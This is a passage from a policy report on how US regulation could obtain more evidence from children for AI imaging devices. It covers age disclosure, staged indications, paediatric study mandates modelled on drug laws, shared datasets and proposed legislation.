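The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the label to state that a device has a change plan and, after each update, to describe what changed, the supporting data and the current performance. A children's hospital could use these descriptions to check whether an update had been tested in children, if the manufacturer reported results by age.

Frequent updates also make drift harder to detect in small groups. In the earlier example, hospitals needed 69 cases in children under two to detect a fall in sensitivity to 80%, and found one a month. If the maker updated the model every six months, hospitals would find about six cases per version. The maker could combine results from several versions, but might then miss a fault in one of them.

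A manufacturer could keep a fixed set of infant X-rays and run every new version of the model on it before release. This would show whether an update had made the model worse on those images, without waiting for new cases. It would not reveal drift caused by new equipment or different patients, so the manufacturer would still have to add recent images from time to time. The manufacturer would also have to keep the developers from tuning the model to the test set.

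## Proposals to obtain more evidence from children, and the objections

Most reformers agree that AI-enabled devices need more evidence from children, but they differ on how hard to push manufacturers to produce it. The mildest proposals would make companies publish what they already know about the ages of their test patients. Others would widen a device's age range in stages as data arrive, or require studies in children as US law does for many drugs. Several proposals would also spend public money on datasets and trial networks, because enough children's scans have to be found whatever the rule.

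### Disclosing ages

Zapotoczny and colleagues want the FDA to record patients' ages in structured data fields instead of free text. Of the 948 indications they examined, only 156 gave a numerical minimum age, and 22 of those also gave a maximum. If both ages had their own fields, a hospital could search for every chest X-ray product that covers a two-month-old without opening hundreds of PDFs. The fields would also avoid arguments about whether a 19-year-old is a child, although the researchers still want the FDA's centres to agree on a definition.

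One proposal is for the FDA to require or strongly encourage results in children for devices labelled for all ages, or at least a strong justification for omitting them. Sammer and other radiologists made a similar request earlier, when only one of more than 100 cleared imaging algorithms was for children. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe*, they asked for public documents to state the intended ages, and for labels to explain the risks and how to reduce them.

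Disclosure costs little when the manufacturer already has the patients' ages, but its value depends on the question. If a form asked only whether the validation data included children, a company could answer yes after testing one 17-year-old. Even a total can mislead, as in this hypothetical test of 200 paediatric patients:

| Age | Patients tested | With the disease | Detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
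| Under 29 days | 0 | 0 | – |
| 29 days to under 2 years | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to under 12 years | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 to 21 years | 154 | 34 | 31 |

The maker could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% in paediatric patients (36 of 40), although it had tested no newborns and only one sick infant. A rule requiring makers to report the whole table would reveal this with almost no extra work.

#### How a mandate could backfire

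R. Brandon Hunter and Chester Koh of Baylor College of Medicine and their colleague Kolaleh Eskandanian support mandatory disclosure but warn against relying on it alone. They argue in Policywise's *Beyond the label* that most barriers to paediatric devices are ultimately financial. If companies have to declare whether a device is for children, and supporting that claim costs as much as before, those that now leave children unmentioned would rationally choose to exclude them explicitly by printing "not indicated for pediatric use".

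Suppose that testing a product in children and applying for the pediatric indication would cost $400,000, and the company expects $250,000 in extra sales. The company will then exclude children from the indication. If grants and a simpler study cut the cost to $200,000, it will include them. A disclosure rule alone would change neither the cost nor the expected sales, so the company would still exclude children.

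This reasoning is sound, but one piece of evidence for it is weak. Hunter, Koh and Eskandanian cite longer review times to suggest that children's devices face a regulatory penalty, but reviews of adult devices took almost as long. They also lead a consortium that supports makers of children's devices, so they have an interest in the support they recommend.

Active exclusion would also have some advantages over silence. A doctor would know that use on a child was off-label and could look for evidence before relying on the result. Some companies would withdraw "all ages" claims they had never tested. But hospitals might stop using products that work in children, and a company that had given up the paediatric market would have less reason to collect data. The FDA could find out which effect was larger by counting how many all-ages devices kept their claim after a mandate, and how many of those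 added results in children.

#### The support that would go with it

Hunter and colleagues want simpler validation, evidence from ordinary care, smaller samples, and incentives like those for orphan drugs and humanitarian use devices. But testing 35 sick children in each age band instead of 139 would double the margin of error. That may be acceptable for software that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, if the label shows the uncertainty.

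The existing incentives do not fit most imaging software. US law gives orphan drugs seven years of market exclusivity and a tax credit for clinical testing. The humanitarian exemption lets a company sell a device without proving effectiveness if the device treats or diagnoses a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. For a diagnostic device, that limit applies to everyone tested, including those who turn out to be healthy, so a chest X-ray product would exceed it in weeks. The FDA also waives its application fee for devices intended solely for children, but this does not help a company that wants to extend an adult product to children.

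### Widening the age range in stages

Zapotoczny and colleagues also propose change plans designed for children. Under such a plan, a manufacturer with little paediatric data would commit to collecting more after release, and the plan would support a wider indication. The FDA would have to relax its current policy, which generally keeps new patient populations out of change plans. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US health department that companies still have limited ability to expand indications without new submissions.

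For pneumothorax software, such a plan might work like this:

1. The FDA authorises the software for patients aged 16 and over.
2. Partner hospitals run it silently on younger patients' X-rays.
3. Once they have a set number of confirmed cases in an age band, the company compares the results with pass marks in the plan.
4. If the software passes, the company adds that band to the indications. If it fails, the age limit stays where it is.

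This version exposes no child to an untested result, but it is slow. If the hospitals took 10,000 X-rays a year of children under two and 50 of them showed a pneumothorax, they would need almost three years to find 139 cases.

A bolder plan would add the children immediately and collect the evidence while doctors used the software. If the device had a sensitivity of 80% in this group, it would flag 40 of the 50 sick children each year, and some of them would get treatment sooner. Nobody would know its specificity in advance. At 95%, it would raise about 500 false alarms a year, but if it often mistook the thymus for disease and its specificity was only 80%, it would raise nearly 2,000.

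The harm from those false alarms depends on how the device is used. In triage, a false alarm moves a healthy child's scan up the queue and delays other patients. If software makes a diagnosis without a doctor, the same error could lead directly to an unnecessary procedure. Early release is therefore easier to defend for triage tools, but only after a small test on stored images has ruled out the largest failures.

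Supporters of early release also point out that doctors already use adult devices on children off-label, often without anyone recording the results. A conditional indication would at least require someone to count the errors. But a paediatric indication could reassure hospitals and increase use before the evidence exists, and the evidence might then never arrive. More than half of the FDA's active surveillance orders have delayed studies. A plan could deal with this by making the wider age range expire on a fixed date unless the company had submitted its results.

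Follow-up also costs money every year, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's growing oversight of AI over a product's life already raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. Paediatric commitments would add to that burden unless hospitals or public funders shared the work.

### A device version of the drug laws

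The radiologists whose warning Health Imaging reported wanted Congress to go further and follow its precedent for medicines. High trial costs and low returns had discouraged companies from studying drugs in children, so Congress passed one law that rewards such studies and another that requires them.

Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, which renewed a scheme from 1997, the FDA can send a company a written request for particular studies of a drug in children. The company may decline. If it carries out the studies as requested, it gets six more months of protection from generic competition, even if the drug does not work in children. The protection also covers sales for adult use, which provide most of the financial benefit.

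The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires a company to assess a drug in children when it applies to market the drug with a new active ingredient, indication, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration. The requirement applies even if the company wants to sell the drug only to adults. The FDA can waive it, for example when the disease does not occur in children, or defer the studies so that adults don't have to wait for the drug. Most orphan drugs are exempt.

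Congress made both laws permanent in 2012. By the early 2020s, they had helped to add paediatric information to about a thousand drug labels, including warnings that a drug had failed in children and corrections to doses that doctors had been guessing. But companies often finish deferred studies years after the adult approval. The reward is also largest for drugs that sell well to adults, which may not be the ones children most need.

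#### Why the reward is hard to copy

A drug with sales of $2 billion a year could earn up to $1 billion during six extra months without generic competition, far more than most paediatric studies cost. The FDA has no equivalent incentive for a company with a 510(k) device. The 510(k) route does not give the first company exclusivity, and later companies can cite its product as their predicate. Blocking close copies would achieve little, because a competitor could train a different model to do the same task.

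Congress would have to offer another incentive, such as grants, tax credits or higher payments from public insurance. Faster review would be a weak incentive, since the median 510(k) review already takes less than five months. Companies rarely extend devices to children voluntarily under the present system. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only 7 of 372 companies had extended a device to children from adults or from an indication with no stated age.

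#### What a requirement would cost

A requirement to study devices in children is easier to apply to software, and would solve the problem that Hunter and colleagues describe. If it applied whatever ages a company claimed, the company could not avoid it by printing "not indicated for pediatric use". Congress would have to cover 510(k) submissions, though, because a requirement limited to premarket approval would, like Section 515A, miss almost every AI-enabled device.

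The main objection is that device companies are often much smaller than drug companies. In Zapotoczny and colleagues' data, 228 of the 372 companies (61%) had only one AI-enabled device, while the six largest together had 233. A large company could buy one collection of children's scans and test several products on it, but a company with one product would have to recover the whole cost from that product's sales. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that some manufacturers have already dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation, and that others avoid medical claims to stay outside the agency's jurisdiction. A heavy requirement for evidence from children could make both responses more common, and adults would lose those tools as well.

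But testing an imaging model costs much less than a drug trial. The enriched study described earlier needs 1,112 images. If three radiologists read each one at an assumed $50 per reading, labelling would cost about $167,000. Obtaining the images could cost more, especially for rare diseases in newborns, but no child would have to take an experimental treatment.

Software also changes faster than drugs do. A study of a drug's active ingredient can remain useful for decades, but a company may replace its model within months. If the law required only one study, before or shortly after release, hospitals would soon be left with results for an old version. Requiring the company to test each major update on a protected set of children's images would work better.

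The most workable requirement would therefore be narrower than the drug law. It could apply to imaging software for conditions that are reasonably common in children, allow companies to test the software on stored scans, and let them sell it for use in adults while they complete the tests. Small companies would still need access to the scans.

### Building the supply of data

The NeoCLIP research programme illustrates the effort involved. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, its researchers assembled more than 20,000 newborn chest X-rays, paired with clinical notes, spanning 16 years. The model learns from images and text together, so experts do not have to label every training image by hand, but they still have to determine the correct labels for the test images.

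NeoCLIP's 20,000 X-rays were collected over 16 years, or about 1,250 a year. Annalise-AI trained its adult software on more than 750,000 studies. At NeoCLIP's rate, one programme would need 600 years to match that, and twenty would need 30 years. A newborn model may not need as many images, because it covers a much narrower range of patients, but few of the images would show any one disease. If 2% of the 20,000 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, there would be 400, many of them probably repeat images of the same babies. Setting aside 139 for testing would leave 261 for training.

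#### Shared datasets

Zapotoczny and colleagues therefore want federal agencies and groups of hospitals to invest in shared paediatric datasets, with methods to link records without revealing who the children are. In one such arrangement, each hospital keeps its own scans, runs the company's model on them and sends back only the results. This reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it, since even summary results could identify a child if a small hospital had seen only one case of a rare disease.

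If companies could download a whole shared dataset, they would train on it, and nobody could then use it for a fair test. An independent body would need to keep part of the collection secret and run tests for companies. Somebody would also have to pay experts to label new scans each year, which is harder to fund than a one-off collection. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced AI legislation that included childhood cancer as a target, according to Constantin (2026) in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*. Money for one disease could pay for valuable data on it, but hospitals would need a broader programme to test most of the devices they use.

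#### Trial units at children's hospitals

Some questions, such as whether a false flag leads emergency doctors to order unnecessary CT scans, need new studies. AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout* describes two ways to organise them. The FDA could set up device trial units at children's hospitals through its existing Pediatric Device Consortia programme, or a public-private partnership could run a national network. A standing network would spare each company from recruiting hospitals, negotiating contracts and training staff from scratch. It could also gather enough cases of a rare disease by combining many sites.

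The FDA already supports five consortia that advise developers of children's devices and provide some early funding. The one that Hunter and colleagues lead has helped more than 250 innovators in 31 states, and those companies later raised over $327 million, according to Policywise. That shows investors were interested, but the companies might have raised some of the money without help, and the total does not measure how many products reached children. Developers of AI software would also have to compete with developers of every other kind of children's device for the consortia's help.

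A network of children's hospitals alone would exclude most children's CT scans, which take place elsewhere. The network would also need some general hospitals, even though each would contribute few cases.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, instead proposed in 2026 that Congress create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Gottlieb had criticised the FDA's approach to AI in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025).

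An academic children's hospital could benefit more than most because it has the patients that commercial developers lack. It could build a model on its own infants' X-rays, test it on later infants in the same wards, and use it without needing to profit from a small market. The test population would closely match the patients the model is used on, which is rarely true of an adult product.

The same closeness limits what the test can show. A model that works in one neonatal unit may depend on that unit's scanners and unusually sick patients, so another hospital would have to validate it again. Any lighter rules Congress adopted for such models would be safer for children if they still required results by age and independent review, since the hospital would be judging its own product. A children's hospital that fell outside the definition of an academic medical centre would get no benefit from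 the lighter rules.

University of California Health, which includes six academic health centres, also proposed supervised trial settings in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). But even with lighter regulation, centres would still need money for engineers and data storage. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, told the health department that uncertain reimbursement and unclear returns already hold back its members' use of AI.

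### What Congress might do next

In October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authorities over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The effect of any such bill on children's hospitals depends mainly on whether it lets the FDA require companies to report results by age, and whether it lets the agency regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. Reporting by age would give the hospitals better information about the products they buy. Regulating hospital-built models could add to the hospitals' costs, and would conflict with Gottlieb's proposal unless Congress exempted the hospitals.

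The draft followed a February report from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees the FDA and plans a bipartisan process to reform it. The report mainly criticised bottlenecks that delay products from reaching patients. A new duty to gather evidence from children would be hard to reconcile with reducing those delays unless companies could sell their products for use in adults while they gathered it.

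Federal rules were still unsettled in early December. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reported on 7 December that states were moving ahead with their own rules on chatbot disclosures, software that writes up consultations, and mental health. Rules on those subjects would not require the manufacturer of an X-ray model to test it on infants.

The law that lets the FDA collect fees from device companies expires at the end of September 2027. This deadline could help these proposals because lawmakers often attach other reforms when they renew the law. They added Section 515A this way in 2007.
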